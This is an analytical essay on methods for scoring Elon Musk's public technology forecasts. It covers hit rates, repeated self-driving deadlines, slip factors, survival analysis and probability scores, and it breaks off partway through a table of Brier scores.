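# Judging the track records of founders who make contrarian technology forecasts

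## Why a founder's forecasting record is hard to read

Some people become trusted technology forecasters because they once bet on something that most informed people expected to fail, and it worked. Founders are especially likely to gain trust this way, because starting a company is a public bet on where a technology is going. Investors, journalists and officials then treat the old success as a reason to believe the founder's next forecast, which may concern a different technology. Checking whether a record deserves that trust requires collecting the founder's predictions, comparing them with what happened, and asking how others would have done on the same questions.

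Elon Musk is the best documented case. He runs Tesla, which makes electric cars, and SpaceX, which builds rockets whose first stage (the large lower section) can land and fly again. Both companies began as bets against majority opinion. In autumn 2016 the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 953 executives from carmakers, suppliers, dealers and technology companies in 42 countries for its *Global Automotive Executive Survey 2017* (2017). Of these executives, 62% believed that battery electric cars would fail because of infrastructure, and 78% believed that fuel cells, which make electricity on board from hydrogen, would be the real breakthrough. In 2023 Tesla's Model Y was the best-selling vehicle in the world, according to Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company that checked 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla.

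The evidence of doubt about rockets is thinner because it comes from individuals. According to Advanced Television (2016), Arianespace, the European launch company, once answered Musk's boasts with advertising that read "You talk. We launch." The Space Review reported that few of the launch executives on a March 2014 panel were concerned about SpaceX's work on reusing rockets. SpaceX landed a first stage in December 2015 and another the following April. The Belfer Center's *Europe's Falcon Moment* puts SpaceX's valuation when it listed on the stock market at roughly $1.8 trillion, several hundred times that of its European counterparts, although that figure also covers businesses other than rockets.

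Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, found that only about 16% of Musk's dated predictions came true on time. A New York Times count, which NDTV summarised, put the figure for his business goals at about 19%, but the total included goals that were not yet due or that nobody could verify. Musk, however, told Tesla staff in March 2025 that his predictions have "a pretty good track record". The Independent's *Two words keep cropping up with Elon Musk's business promises* quotes the remark beside a long list of self-driving deadlines that had come and gone.

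The big bets and the poor percentages are compatible, because they measure different things.

### Direction, size, date and delivery

Musk gave his own explanation at Tesla's 2018 shareholder meeting, saying, "It pretty much always happens, but not exactly on the time frame" (Wieczner 2018, *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla's Model 3 Production Delays*). That is partly right, but his predictions have also gone wrong in ways other than lateness.

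A founder's prediction usually combines claims about the direction of a change (cars will go electric), its size (at this price, with this range, in these numbers), its date, and who will deliver it (the founder's own company). Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

In November 2019 Musk said that production of the Cybertruck, Tesla's electric pickup, would start in late 2021, that the base version would cost $39,900, and that the best version would travel more than 500 miles on a charge. Tesla held its first delivery event on November 30, 2023. The cheapest version it announced cost $60,990, and the range was about 320 to 340 miles. Hudson Labs therefore records three misses, one for date and two for size (price and range). Tesla did build and sell an electric pickup, but the tally doesn't count that as a success. Musk's "pretty much always happens" doesn't fit very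 well either, because the truck did arrive late, but without the $39,900 version.

By contrast, the bet that made Musk's name gave a clear direction but no dates. *The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan* (Musk, 2006) set out a sequence: build an expensive sports car, use the money to build a cheaper car, then a cheaper one still, and so help to move the world towards a "solar electric economy". Its one numerical forecast was that the second model would cost roughly half the sports car's $89,000. Greenberg and M. reasonably leave undated predictions out of their count, because a prediction without a deadline can never be false, only true or not true yet. But a hit rate for dated claims can therefore be accurate and still leave out the forecast people most admire.

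Ten years later, observers still disagreed about whether that plan had worked. Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, judged it by its sequence of steps and described it as "in the final stages of completion". Fox Business, in *Elon Musk's (Ahem: Secret) Tesla Master Plan*, checked the details of the original wording, including the promised price, and concluded that things had not gone according to plan.

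Whether the founder's own company will deliver should be judged separately, because people can be sure of a technology and still doubt the firm. As vice-chairman of General Motors, for example, Bob Lutz championed the Volt, a car with a lithium-ion battery and a small engine to recharge it, and in 2009 he spoke of a coming age of electrically driven vehicles. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* (2017), he complained that Tesla lost money on every car and had no technology that others could not get. It would be a mistake to score Lutz as a sceptic about electric cars, because his doubts were about Tesla.

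Musk claims to have started from a similar position. In the 2016 plan he wrote that he had thought Tesla's chances were very low, and that starting any car company was idiotic but starting an electric one was "idiocy squared". If so, he was confident that cars would go electric but doubted that Tesla would succeed, and the company's survival beat his own forecast. But he wrote this after Tesla had succeeded, when long odds made a better story, and the 2006 plan doesn't estimate the company's chances.

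The same split changes how the doubters look. In KPMG's survey, most executives thought battery cars would fail, yet half rated them an extremely important trend up to 2025, which put them first on the list. They expected the cars to matter for a while and then lose. They also gave no date for the failure, so their claim has the same defect as Musk's 2006 plan. In rocketry, Dan Dumbacher, a former NASA official, warned in April 2014 that engineers had spent a great deal of time and money trying to make the space shuttle's engines reusable and had still not fully succeeded. As SpaceNews pointed out after the first landings, his caution concerned the cost of refurbishment, which a successful landing does not settle.

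### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what will happen, which can turn out true or false | Musk in April 2021: the Model Y will probably be the world's best-selling vehicle in 2022 (it was, in 2023) |
| Target | A statement of what someone is trying to achieve, which that person may set early on purpose | Tesla's aim in April 2020 of installing 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of the year |
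| Contrarian forecast | A forecast that most informed people thought unlikely at the time | Saying in autumn 2016 that battery cars would beat fuel cell cars |
| Settled claim | A prediction whose deadline has passed and whose outcome anyone can check | "One million robotaxis in 2020" is settled; "20 million Teslas a year before 2030" is not |
| Hit rate | The share of settled claims that came true as stated, deadline included | Five hits among 20 settled claims make a hit rate of 25% |
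| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and results | Of ten claims that someone holds at 50%, about five should come true |
| Baseline | The forecast against which one compares another | "Next year's sales will equal this year's" |

The biggest difficulty in reading a founder's record is that the same statement can be both a forecast and a target. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible with the information available, and goals as what you would like to happen. Managers also confuse the two, sometimes by being too cautious. OTexts' *Key principles* describes companies that use forecasts as targets and set them low so that they are easier to beat. If both are judged by whether they meet their forecasts, a founder who sets early dates to hurry the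 engineers will look like a bad forecaster and the cautious manager will look like a good one, even though neither gave an honest estimate.

In 2024, Musk wrote that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting, so half of his predictions should be late and half early. Greenberg and M. apply this standard and conclude that he is extremely overconfident, since far fewer than half of his predictions come true on time. The test is reasonable, but it applies a standard he stated in 2024 to claims going back to 2012. In 2018, he told Tesla's shareholders that he was "typically optimistic" about dates and was trying to recalibrate.

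Neither calibration nor hit rate measures how hard the questions were. In Greenberg and M.'s archery comparison, hitting 16% of shots is terrible for someone aiming at a large target ten feet away but could be superb for someone shooting at distant drones from a galloping horse. A baseline is needed to account for this difference in difficulty. The forecasting textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* makes the point with the question "compared to what?"

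Deciding whether a forecast is settled can also take care. In April 2024, for example, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 it would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, scores the first as false and treats the second as the same prediction with a later date. But the wording also changed, and the second deadline hasn't passed, so a fair scorer would record one settled claim and one open one.

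### How a founder differs from an outside forecaster

A founder who predicts the spread of electric cars can help bring that about by building them, which a pundit cannot do. Some of a founder's forecasts therefore come true because the founder made them happen, and a few are barely forecasts at all. In July 2019, Musk said that Tesla would choose and announce a site for its European factory before the end of the year, and he announced it in November. Hudson Labs counts that as a success. Greenberg and M. exclude claims that Musk could very easily make come true, which seems the better rule for measuring foresight.

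A founder's influence can also reach well beyond their own company. *GM doffs cap to Tesla* (Mathioudakis, 2009) reports a speech at the 2009 Los Angeles Auto Show in which Lutz said that Tesla had given GM "the major impetus" for the Volt, because it let him show his colleagues that somebody else believed in lithium-ion batteries. He added that just about every car company was by then planning a lithium-ion vehicle. Lutz was promoting the Volt that day, and this is one man's account of how a board made its decision. Still, if he was even partly right, Musk helped to cause the industry's turn to electric cars as well as foreseeing it. Helping to cause a change is an achievement, but it doesn't show that he can forecast things he has no such influence over, such as the Chinese property market, about which he also made a prediction in 2012.

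Founders also gain from being believed. In April 2024, with Tesla's car sales declining, Musk told investors that anyone who doubted the company would solve self-driving should not own its shares, as Fortune (2024) reported. Such belief raises the share price, which makes it cheaper to raise the money that might make the forecast come true. Pundits also profit from their confidence, but they seldom own a fifth of the company they are making predictions about. Investors' belief can also last a long time without results. In *Tesla's Roadmap to Nowhere*, a hostile commentary, Karpf counts none of the tasks in one of Tesla's master plans as complete and notes that the stock still rose two-hundredfold.

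A founder's record is also hard to read because founders often attract attention only after they succeed. Musk noted in 2016 that only two American car companies, Ford and Tesla, had never gone bankrupt. In his 2009 speech, Lutz mentioned another newcomer planning lithium-ion cars, Fisker. Fisker Automotive filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and its founder's forecasts are studied far less than Musk's, though both men had bet on the same technology. A reader who starts with the survivor will find a bold forecast that came true, but will learn little about how often such forecasts do.

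### What to ask of any record

This raises five questions: what exactly did the founder say, did it happen, what did others expect, what does the record leave out, and what was the statement meant to achieve? A modest example is Musk's prediction in January 2020 that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year.

The prediction is well worded. It names a quantity, a threshold, a year and a company, and only "comfortably" is vague. Tesla delivered 499,550 cars, about 0.09% below the threshold, so Hudson Labs is correct under a strict rule to mark the claim as a miss.

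A missed forecast can still be quite informative when compared with what others expected. Tesla delivered 367,500 cars in 2019, so Musk's forecast of at least 500,000 for 2020 implied growth of at least 36%. He missed by 450 cars, whereas a forecast of no growth would have missed by about 132,000. No growth is a weak baseline for a young company, and a better comparison would use stock analysts' forecasts from January 2020.

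Musk's delivery forecasts make him look reckless, nearly perfect or too cautious, depending on which year a writer picks. For 2019 he first tweeted a forecast of 500,000 cars, corrected it within hours to 400,000 deliveries, and missed both figures. For 2021 Tesla expected deliveries to grow by more than 50%, and they grew by 87%. For 2022 Musk again promised growth of more than 50%, but deliveries grew by 40%. Lists of his forecasts also give different impressions depending on which goals they include. Fortune (2016) found that Musk had already met 12 of the 20 milestones in his 2012 stock plan, well before the plan's 2022 deadline. In *Elon Musk delivered on Tesla's 'mission impossible' goals before*, Tully (2025) credits him with reaching pay targets that had looked out of reach. He had years to meet those goals, but only months to meet many of his public deadlines.

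Musk gave the 2020 figure of 500,000 on an earnings call, to people deciding whether to hold Tesla's stock. That does not make it dishonest, and it was very nearly right. But it is unclear whether the figure was his honest middle estimate, a target for the factories, or a number he thought investors needed to hear.

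## Collecting the predictions

Calculating Musk's hit rate requires deciding which of his many thousands of public remarks to count. Three groups have done this using different sources and rules, so their percentages are hard to compare.

The New York Times published the largest count in June 2026. The newspaper reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments from the previous 15 years and, as NDTV reported, identified 602 business goals with future deadlines. The goals concerned Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, Neuralink (which makes brain implants) and The Boring Company (which digs tunnels). FlowingData, a site about data graphics, describes the material more narrowly, as Musk's posts on X and Tesla's earnings calls since 2011.

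Greenberg and M. made their count in 2025 for Clearer Thinking, a site that offers tools for better reasoning. They searched Twitter for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", searched Google for news stories and interviews, and asked an AI research tool for as many predictions as it could find, whether or not they had come true. They then checked each result by hand. Hudson Labs covered only Tesla, from February 2019 to May 2026, and judged the outcomes in July 2026.

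| | New York Times | Greenberg and M. | Hudson Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Musk's companies | Anything | Tesla |
| Sources | Posts and public comments, including Tesla earnings calls | Twitter, Google and an AI research tool | Earnings calls, posts, interviews and presentations |
| What counts | Business goals with a future deadline | Predictions past their deadline, except trivial ones and ones Musk could easily make come true | Dated predictions, including those not yet due |
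| Number of claims | 602 | 43 | 151 |
| True on time | 19% of all goals | 7 of 43 (16%) | 8 of the 44 settled claims among the first 47 listed (18%) |

The Hudson Labs figure in the table covers 47 predictions from February 2019 to January 2022. Of these, 8 came true on time, 36 did not, 2 are not yet due, and Hudson Labs could not resolve 1. These early predictions may not be typical of the whole list.

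### Choosing the sources first

To compile a fair list, the scorer chooses the sources and time period before anyone looks up the results, then reads everything in those sources and records every claim that qualifies. Without a plan, people tend to search for the predictions they already remember, which are mostly the spectacular ones.

Tesla's earnings call of July 24, 2019 shows what a full reading adds. Hudson Labs lists five predictions from it. Musk said that the Shanghai factory would be making Model 3s in volume by the end of the year, that Tesla would roughly break even in the third quarter and make a profit in the fourth, and that it would choose a site for a European factory before the year ended. All three came true. He also gave dates for a battery event and for the opening of the European factory, and missed both. Few people listing Musk's predictions from memory would include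 the one about breaking even, while many would include the million robotaxis (driverless taxis) he had promised on stage three months earlier.

The kind of source may also affect the hit rate. Among the 44 settled claims from Hudson Labs, 7 of the 34 that Musk made in posts or on earnings calls came true on time, compared with only 1 of the 10 he made in interviews, speeches and product presentations. These numbers are too small to prove a pattern. If the pattern is real, counting only posts and earnings calls will give him a higher hit rate than counting all of these sources.

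A rule such as "every earnings call from 2011 to 2025" also lets a scorer collect predictions from General Motors in the same way. It works less well for founders whose companies never went public, because they have no earnings calls to read. To compare one of these founders with Musk, a scorer would need a source that both have, such as interviews in the same trade magazines.

### Writing down the deadline and the test

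For each claim, the scorer should copy the exact words, the date and the place, then write down the deadline and what would count as success. It is best to do this before checking the outcome, because many of Musk's dates leave room for interpretation.

Hudson Labs read "a couple of months", said in January 2020, as March 31, and "by summer" as the September equinox. When Musk gave a range of one to three months for announcing a factory site, it allowed him the full three. These are mostly generous readings, which is fine as long as the scorer reads everyone's dates the same way.

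A forecast with a long range of dates is best recorded as two claims, a central estimate and an outer limit, because the verdict can depend on which date counts as the deadline. In 2011, Musk said that SpaceX could reach Mars in about 10 years, or "worst case 15 to 20 years", as NDTV reported. The central estimate failed in 2021, but the outer limit remains open until 2031.

What counts as success can be harder to agree on than the date. In February 2019, Musk said that Tesla's self-driving system would be "feature-complete" that year. Hudson Labs judged this by whether the car could drive without supervision. The term could also mean that the car had every driving feature but still needed a driver to watch it. Judging the prediction that way would require a list of the features and evidence about each one, and might give a different result.

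Sometimes the test is clear but the company does not publish the necessary figure. Musk expected Tesla to be making more than 1,000 Model Ys a week by mid-2020, but Tesla reported Model Y and Model 3 production together, so Hudson Labs left the claim unresolved. Musk also expected Tesla to reach a production rate of one million Powerwalls (home batteries) a year in 2022. Hudson Labs did not know how many Powerwalls Tesla had made, but it marked the claim as a miss because one million would have held at least 13.5 gigawatt-hours, and Tesla installed only 6.5 gigawatt-hours of storage of all kinds that year.

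The scorer should also keep any words that weaken a claim. In April 2020 Musk said that Tesla *could* deploy robotaxis in some markets in 2021, if regulators approved. Hudson Labs counts this as a miss, which seems a little harsh, since he said only that it was possible. Marking such claims as hedged lets readers see what the hit rate would be without them.

Some famous statements don't belong on the list because they aren't predictions. The Daily Beast's report on the Times count includes among Musk's unfulfilled promises his 2018 statement that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. The statement was false when he made it, and he and Tesla paid $40 million to settle the resulting case without admitting wrongdoing. It was a claim about the present, so it is evidence about his honesty rather than his foresight.

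A scorer who excludes claims that Musk could easily make come true must exclude failures as well as successes, or Musk's record will look worse than it is. This rule removes three of the eight successes from Hudson Labs: two announcements of factory sites, and the release of a limited self-driving test version on a day that Musk had named eight days earlier. It also removes three failures, because Tesla controlled the date of its Battery Day, an event for investors, and Musk missed three dates for it. Without these six claims, 5 of 38 predictions succeeded, or 13%.

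### Vague claims and the denominator

Some claims are too vague to give a clear deadline, so Greenberg and M. sometimes infer one, as they did for Musk's 2012 claim that China could not hide its property crisis "for much longer". That phrase could reasonably mean two years or ten, and a scorer who already knows what happened to Chinese property can choose the reading that gives the result they prefer. A written rule for interpreting phrases such as "soon" and "much longer" reduces this risk.

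Another option is to leave vague claims out. New Space Economy (2026), a study of SpaceX's schedules, omits claims it cannot verify rather than estimating what happened. That is reasonable for a study of delays, but a general record should also show readers how often the founder's claims were too vague to check. The Times kept such goals in its total and put them in a separate category, which is more informative.

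Greenberg and M. say they dropped only a few claims for having no deadline or being impossible to verify, and they publish a list of seven. Two had come true, including one that the internet would absorb all other media. The other five had not happened or could not be checked, including one that Neuralink implants would replace phones. Adding all seven would change the result from 7 out of 43 (16%) to 9 out of 50 (18%), so leaving them out made little difference.

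In the Times count, by contrast, the treatment of vague goals matters a great deal. NDTV gives the results as 19% achieved on time, 35% late or never achieved, 33% unverifiable and 13% not yet due. In numbers, that is roughly 114, 211, 199 and 78 goals. The headline figure of 19% is a share of all 602, but only the first two groups are settled, so the hit rate is:

19 ÷ (19 + 35) ≈ 35%

The similarity between the Times's 19% and Greenberg and M.'s 16% is therefore misleading. Greenberg and M. counted only settled predictions, so their figure should be compared with 35%.

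Musk met between 22% (19 of 87) and 60% (52 of 87) of the goals that have come due, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones succeeded. Neither extreme is likely. Companies usually announce their successes, which suggests that more of the unverifiable goals failed than succeeded, but many were too vague to judge.

It is also unclear what the Times counted as on time. NDTV and Taiwan's Liberty Times (魏, 2026, *馬斯克602項目標承諾 紐時分析僅19％準時達成*) put every late goal in the 35%, but a Greek report (Νιάκα, 2026, *Ο Ίλον Μασκ «έταξε» 602 πράγματα. Πόσα από αυτά πέτυχε;*) describes these goals as "significantly" late or never achieved. The Daily Beast reports that SpaceX completed 32% of its roughly 150 goals within a year of the target date, and that 19% were more than a year late or never achieved. The Times may therefore have allowed a year's grace for all the goals, but these summaries do not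 confirm it.

At least 10 of the 36 misses in the Hudson Labs sample came true within a year of the deadline, and counting them as successes would raise the hit rate from 18% to about 41%. Different treatment of late successes could also help explain why The Daily Beast's figures imply that 63% of SpaceX's settled goals succeeded, whereas Greenberg and M. counted only 2 of 10 SpaceX predictions as true. Whether late successes deserve credit is a question about scoring, but anyone who publishes a count should at least state how it treats them.

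Trends need the same care. Several reports say that Musk met nearly three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015 but fewer than half of those he set in 2020. According to 魏, there were 13 goals in 2015 and 27 in 2020. "Nearly three-quarters" of 13 is probably nine, and one more or one fewer would change the rate by about eight percentage points. If the goals in each year were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate would be about 42% to 87% for nine out of 13, and about 31% to 66% for 13 out of 27, the most that "fewer than half" allows. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the two years alone are weak evidence of a decline.

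FlowingData's summary of the yearly figures is better evidence. Musk has announced more goals over time, but the number he achieves each year has changed little in the past five years, and the rate of failure appears to be rising. His success rate has fallen partly because more of the recent goals are not yet due. A fair comparison between years would count only goals already met or missed.

### Self-driving cars and repeated deadlines

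Anyone collecting predictions has to decide how to handle one that is repeated with a new date, as Musk's promises about self-driving cars have been. More than 60 of the goals in the Times count concern autonomy or robotaxis, according to The Daily Beast, which dates the first promise of full self-driving to 2016. The Next Web traces the claim that Teslas would drive themselves "next year" to 2014, when Musk said he was confident that in less than a year drivers could go from a highway's on-ramp to its exit without touching any controls. The two starting dates differ partly because highway driving and full self-driving are different claims.

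Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years* quotes Musk saying in 2019 that he was "very confident" there would be robotaxis the next year. In July 2025 he told investors that Tesla's robotaxis would cover half of the US population by the end of that year. The Mashable article *Heres everything Elon Musk promised in 2025* marks that claim as a failure. The table lists the ten missed self-driving predictions in the Hudson Labs sample.

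| Date of claim | What Musk said | Deadline | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Full self-driving will be feature-complete | End of 2019 | Complete system |
| February 2019 | A driver will be able to sleep until the car arrives | End of 2020 | No human intervention |
| April 2019 | The car will drive itself without human intervention | Mid-2020 | No human intervention |
| April 2019 | One million robotaxis will be on the road | End of 2020 | Robotaxi service |
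| May 2019 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2019 | No human intervention |
| January 2020 | Full self-driving will be feature-complete | March 2020 | Complete system |
| April 2020 | Robotaxi functions will be ready | End of 2020 | Robotaxi service |
| April 2020 | Robotaxis could operate in some markets | End of 2021 | Robotaxi service |
| July 2020 | The basics of driving in all conditions will be complete | End of 2020 | Complete system |
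| January 2021 | The system will be more reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Safety |

Tesla began offering paid robotaxi rides in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about ten cars and a safety monitor in the front seat of each. By June 2026 it was offering driverless rides in parts of Texas, NDTV reported. But the self-driving software in customers' own cars still required an attentive driver in July 2026, according to Hudson Labs. A scorer should therefore treat the Texas service and customers' cars as separate outcomes, because only the Texas service has operated without a driver.

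Hudson Labs counts a prediction once if Musk repeats it with the same date, but counts it again if he changes the date. Under that rule, self-driving accounts for ten misses. Counting all ten as one miss raises the hit rate in the sample from 18% to 23% (8 out of 35), while grouping them by the four types in the table raises it to 21% (8 out of 38). Self-driving is the best-known example of Musk's lateness, but combining its misses changes his overall hit rate by only about five percentage points at most.

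Other predictions are repeated too. The sample includes three dates for Battery Day, three figures for car output in 2019, two dates for a self-driving subscription and two similar goals for battery cells. Merging these groups too leaves 8 successes out of 29, or 28%, which is a more noticeable change. Merging repeats always raises the success rate, because founders often set a new deadline after missing one but have no reason to repeat a prediction that has come true. For example, Tesla held Battery Day once, in September 2020, but the three dates predicted for it were counted as three misses.

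The right count depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to believe Musk's next date for self-driving should count every earlier date, since each time he had another chance to learn from the last mistake and choose a later one. Someone judging his understanding of technology in general should give the series much less weight than ten independent misses, because he missed all the dates by underestimating how hard self-driving was.

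The practical solution is to keep every dated statement on the list, label those that belong together, and publish the hit rate both with each statement counted separately and with each group counted once. A new date should not replace the old one, or a founder could avoid every miss by postponing the deadline shortly before it arrived. It is reasonable to make an exception for a misstatement that the speaker corrects within hours, such as Musk's tweet about 500,000 cars in 2019, because only the corrected figure was a forecast he was prepared to defend.

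### Looking for missing successes

Many published lists of Musk's predictions are useless for calculating a hit rate because their writers picked predictions that failed. The Next Web lists seven of his "most outlandish" predictions, and Gizmodo and Mashable say in their headlines that their articles are about broken promises. *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) describes a long record of his companies missing aggressive deadlines. Such articles can help a scorer find claims, but the scorer should then read the whole speech or earnings call in which each claim appeared and record every other prediction that qualifies.

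Greenberg and M. recognise that journalists may report Musk's failures and ignore his successes, which would make the failures easier to find and could have affected their count. Greenberg and M. think this is more likely for his recent predictions because the press has become more hostile to him. They say they used several search methods and released an early version so that readers could suggest missing predictions. Thousands of people saw it, and their corrections did not meaningfully change the result.

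This precaution is good but incomplete. Readers who send in suggestions have mostly seen the same news coverage, and few will remember that a factory opened on schedule. Raising the result from 7 out of 43 to 50%, the rate Musk says he aims for, would take 29 missing successes and no missing failures. The list could be missing that many, since the Times identified about 114 goals that it classed as achieved on time.

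The two counts give a rough idea of the possible bias. Greenberg and M. list 7 successes and 36 failures, while the Times lists about 114 and 211. Greenberg and M. therefore have about 6% as many successes as the Times and 17% as many failures. We would expect this if failures were easier to find, but the different rules could also explain it, since the Times apparently did not exclude easy goals and may have allowed a year's grace.

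Even if press bias explains the entire difference, Musk's hit rate on the Times's settled goals is only about 35%. His hit rate on all the goals that have come due would reach 50% only if about three-quarters of the unverifiable ones came true without leaving enough public evidence for the Times to confirm them.

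## Scoring hits, misses and lateness

The simplest way to score a list of predictions is to mark each one as a hit or a miss. This works well for yes-or-no claims, such as whether Tesla would announce a factory site by December, but badly for quantities, because a tiny error counts the same as a huge one.

A hit-or-miss tally treats narrow and wide misses as equal failures. Musk's forecast of more than 500,000 deliveries in 2020 counts as a miss because Tesla fell 450 cars short. But Tesla's first count was not precise enough to confirm so small a gap. According to S&P Global (2021), the company warned that the final figure could differ by 0.5% or more, or about 2,500 cars. Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2020 Update* (2021) rounded the number up to half a million. Tesla also aimed to be installing 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of 2020, but Hudson Labs cites an estimate that its best quarter up to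 early 2023 averaged about 32 a week.

The percentage error separates them. The table applies it to four of Musk's delivery forecasts, converting his forecasts of growth into numbers of cars.

| Year | Forecast | Deliveries | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 400,000 | 367,500 | −8.1% | Miss |
| 2020 | More than 500,000 | 499,550 | −0.09% | Miss |
| 2021 | More than 749,000 | 936,222 | +25% | Hit |
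| 2022 | More than 1.40 million | 1.31 million | −6.7% | Miss |

One of Musk's four forecasts here was a hit, but his average error was only about 10%. The hit was also the forecast furthest from the result, partly because "more than 50%" growth is a minimum rather than a best guess. Still, any of the three misses would have been more useful to a supplier deciding how many parts to make for Tesla.

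### Partial credit

Some scorers give partial credit to predictions that come true late. One is MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), a satirical website whose list of predictions is serious. In October 2026 it listed 94 predictions: 8 successes, 14 late successes, 5 partial successes, 46 failures and 21 still pending. Of the 73 that were no longer pending, 8 (11%) came true in full and on time.

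The site's headline figure is 24%, because it counts a late success as half. The arithmetic works only if partial successes also count as half:

(8 + 14 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 73 ≈ 24%

Giving full credit to both groups would raise the result to 37%. The choice of rule can therefore more than triple Musk's score for the same outcomes.

Half credit is also a poor measure of lateness. Musk said deliveries of the redesigned Model S would begin in May 2021, and they began on June 10. That prediction would get the same half point as one that came true five years late. The rule also rewards promising early dates, since a founder who is sure a product will ship eventually can promise it for next month and still get half a point. And the score for an old list tends to rise over the years, because a failure can later become a late success but not the other way around. It is better to report the strict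 hit rate and measure lateness separately.

### The slip factor

The slip factor compares the time something took with the time the forecaster allowed:

slip factor = time from forecast to outcome ÷ time from forecast to deadline

A slip factor of 1 means the predicted event happened on time, 2 means it took twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means it came early.

Musk said on November 21, 2019 that production of the Cybertruck would start in late 2021. If the deadline was the last day of 2021, he allowed 771 days. Tesla held its first delivery event on November 30, 2023, after 1,470 days, so the slip factor is 1,470 ÷ 771, or about 1.9. Reading "late 2021" as October 1 would raise it to 2.2. Both figures are slightly too high because Musk was forecasting the start of production, which comes before delivery.

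The next table uses the dates that Hudson Labs recorded for some of Musk's other forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome | Days late | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Y production starts | October 23, 2019 | September 22, 2020 | January 2020 | About 240 early | 0.3 |
| European factory opens | July 24, 2019 | December 31, 2021 | March 22, 2022 | 81 | 1.1 |
| Model S Plaid arrives | January 29, 2020 | December 31, 2020 | June 10, 2021 | 161 | 1.5 |
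| Self-driving subscription | April 29, 2020 | December 31, 2020 | July 17, 2021 | 198 | 1.8 |
| Cybertruck | November 21, 2019 | December 31, 2021 | November 30, 2023 | 699 | 1.9 |
| Self-driving subscription, new date | January 27, 2021 | March 27, 2021 | July 17, 2021 | 112 | 2.9 |
| Tesla Insurance | April 24, 2019 | May 24, 2019 | August 28, 2019 | 96 | 4.2 |

Tesla Insurance was only about three months late, but it has the highest slip factor because Musk had allowed just one month. The Cybertruck was almost two years late, but its slip factor is less than half as large. A scorer should report both the delay in days, which matters to a customer waiting for a truck, and the slip factor, which is more useful for judging Musk's optimism.

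In the two rows for the self-driving subscription, Musk's second date was closer to the actual date than his first, yet its slip factor is worse because he made the forecast when less time remained. A founder who corrects a date as the deadline approaches can therefore look less accurate than one who doesn't. To avoid this, a scorer can calculate the slip factor from the first date announced and report later dates separately.

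### Claims that are still unfulfilled

A slip factor requires an outcome date, which the worst predictions don't have. Leaving those predictions out makes a founder look more punctual. For example, MuskOmeter reports that Musk's late predictions take twice as long as promised on average, but that average covers only the ones that eventually came true and excludes the 46 failures.

The *Elon Time Translator* (2026), another satirical site, instead assigns a slip factor of 20 to anything that never happened. It reports an average of 11.2 across 68 cases, of which 31 are unresolved. If those 31 all received a 20, the other 37 average about 3.8, and assigning 10 instead would reduce the overall average to 6.6. Most of the reported average therefore comes from an invented figure.

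An unfulfilled claim is best recorded as "at least this late". In September 2020 Musk said that Tesla would have a fully autonomous $25,000 car in about three years. Tesla had not launched one by July 16, 2026, when Hudson Labs assessed the claim, so the slip factor (elapsed time divided by predicted time) was at least 1.94 and still rising. By the same date, the slip factor was at least 4.3 for the forecast of one million robotaxis and at least 6.1 for the forecast of a car that drives itself without human intervention.

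Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for data of this kind. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Applied to forecasts, the most common technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, estimates the share of claims still unfulfilled at each point in time.

This example uses the three unfulfilled claims above and six fulfilled ones from the table, leaving out the second subscription date. By the time the Cybertruck arrives, at a slip factor of 1.91, five of the nine have come true and four, or 44%, remain unfulfilled. The $25,000 car leaves the calculation at 1.94 because nobody knows how much later it will be, so three claims remain. Tesla Insurance, one of those three, arrives at 4.2, which cuts the estimated share still unfulfilled by a third, from 44% to 30%.

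The median slip factor, the point at which that share first drops below half, is 1.91 here. Using only the six fulfilled claims would lower it to about 1.6. Nine hand-picked claims can't show how late Tesla usually is, but they do show that a scorer who ignores unfulfilled claims will underestimate lateness.

New Space Economy applied the method to SpaceX's new rockets and spacecraft. The median slip factor was 3.09 for the seven completed projects and 3.19 after adding the overdue Mars missions. The increase is small partly because an overdue project's slip factor rises slowly when its deadline was set far ahead. In 2016, SpaceX announced a crewed Mars landing for 2024, and by June 2026 the landing's slip factor was only "at least 1.3". Every completed project had a higher slip factor, so the landing drops out of the calculation before any completed project is counted and doesn't affect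 the median.

Survival analysis also assumes that unfulfilled claims will eventually come true, at about the same pace as others still open. This makes little sense for cancelled projects such as Red Dragon, a capsule that SpaceX planned to send to Mars in 2018 but dropped in 2017. A scorer should list abandoned projects separately, since a founder who finishes half his projects slightly late is very different from one who finishes all of them slightly late.

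### Scoring probabilities

Neither the hit rate nor the slip factor takes account of how confident the forecaster was. If a founder says that a product has a 60% chance of shipping this year and it doesn't, that is a much smaller error than saying it will certainly ship. Two standard scores measure this:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = average of ln(*q*)

Here *p* is the stated probability that the claim will come true, *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower Brier scores are better. Log scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

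Suppose that three people had each estimated the chance that Musk's four delivery forecasts would come true. Only the one for 2021 did.

| Forecaster | Probability for 2019, 2020 and 2022 | Probability for 2021 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes Musk | 90% | 90% | 0.61 | −1.75 |
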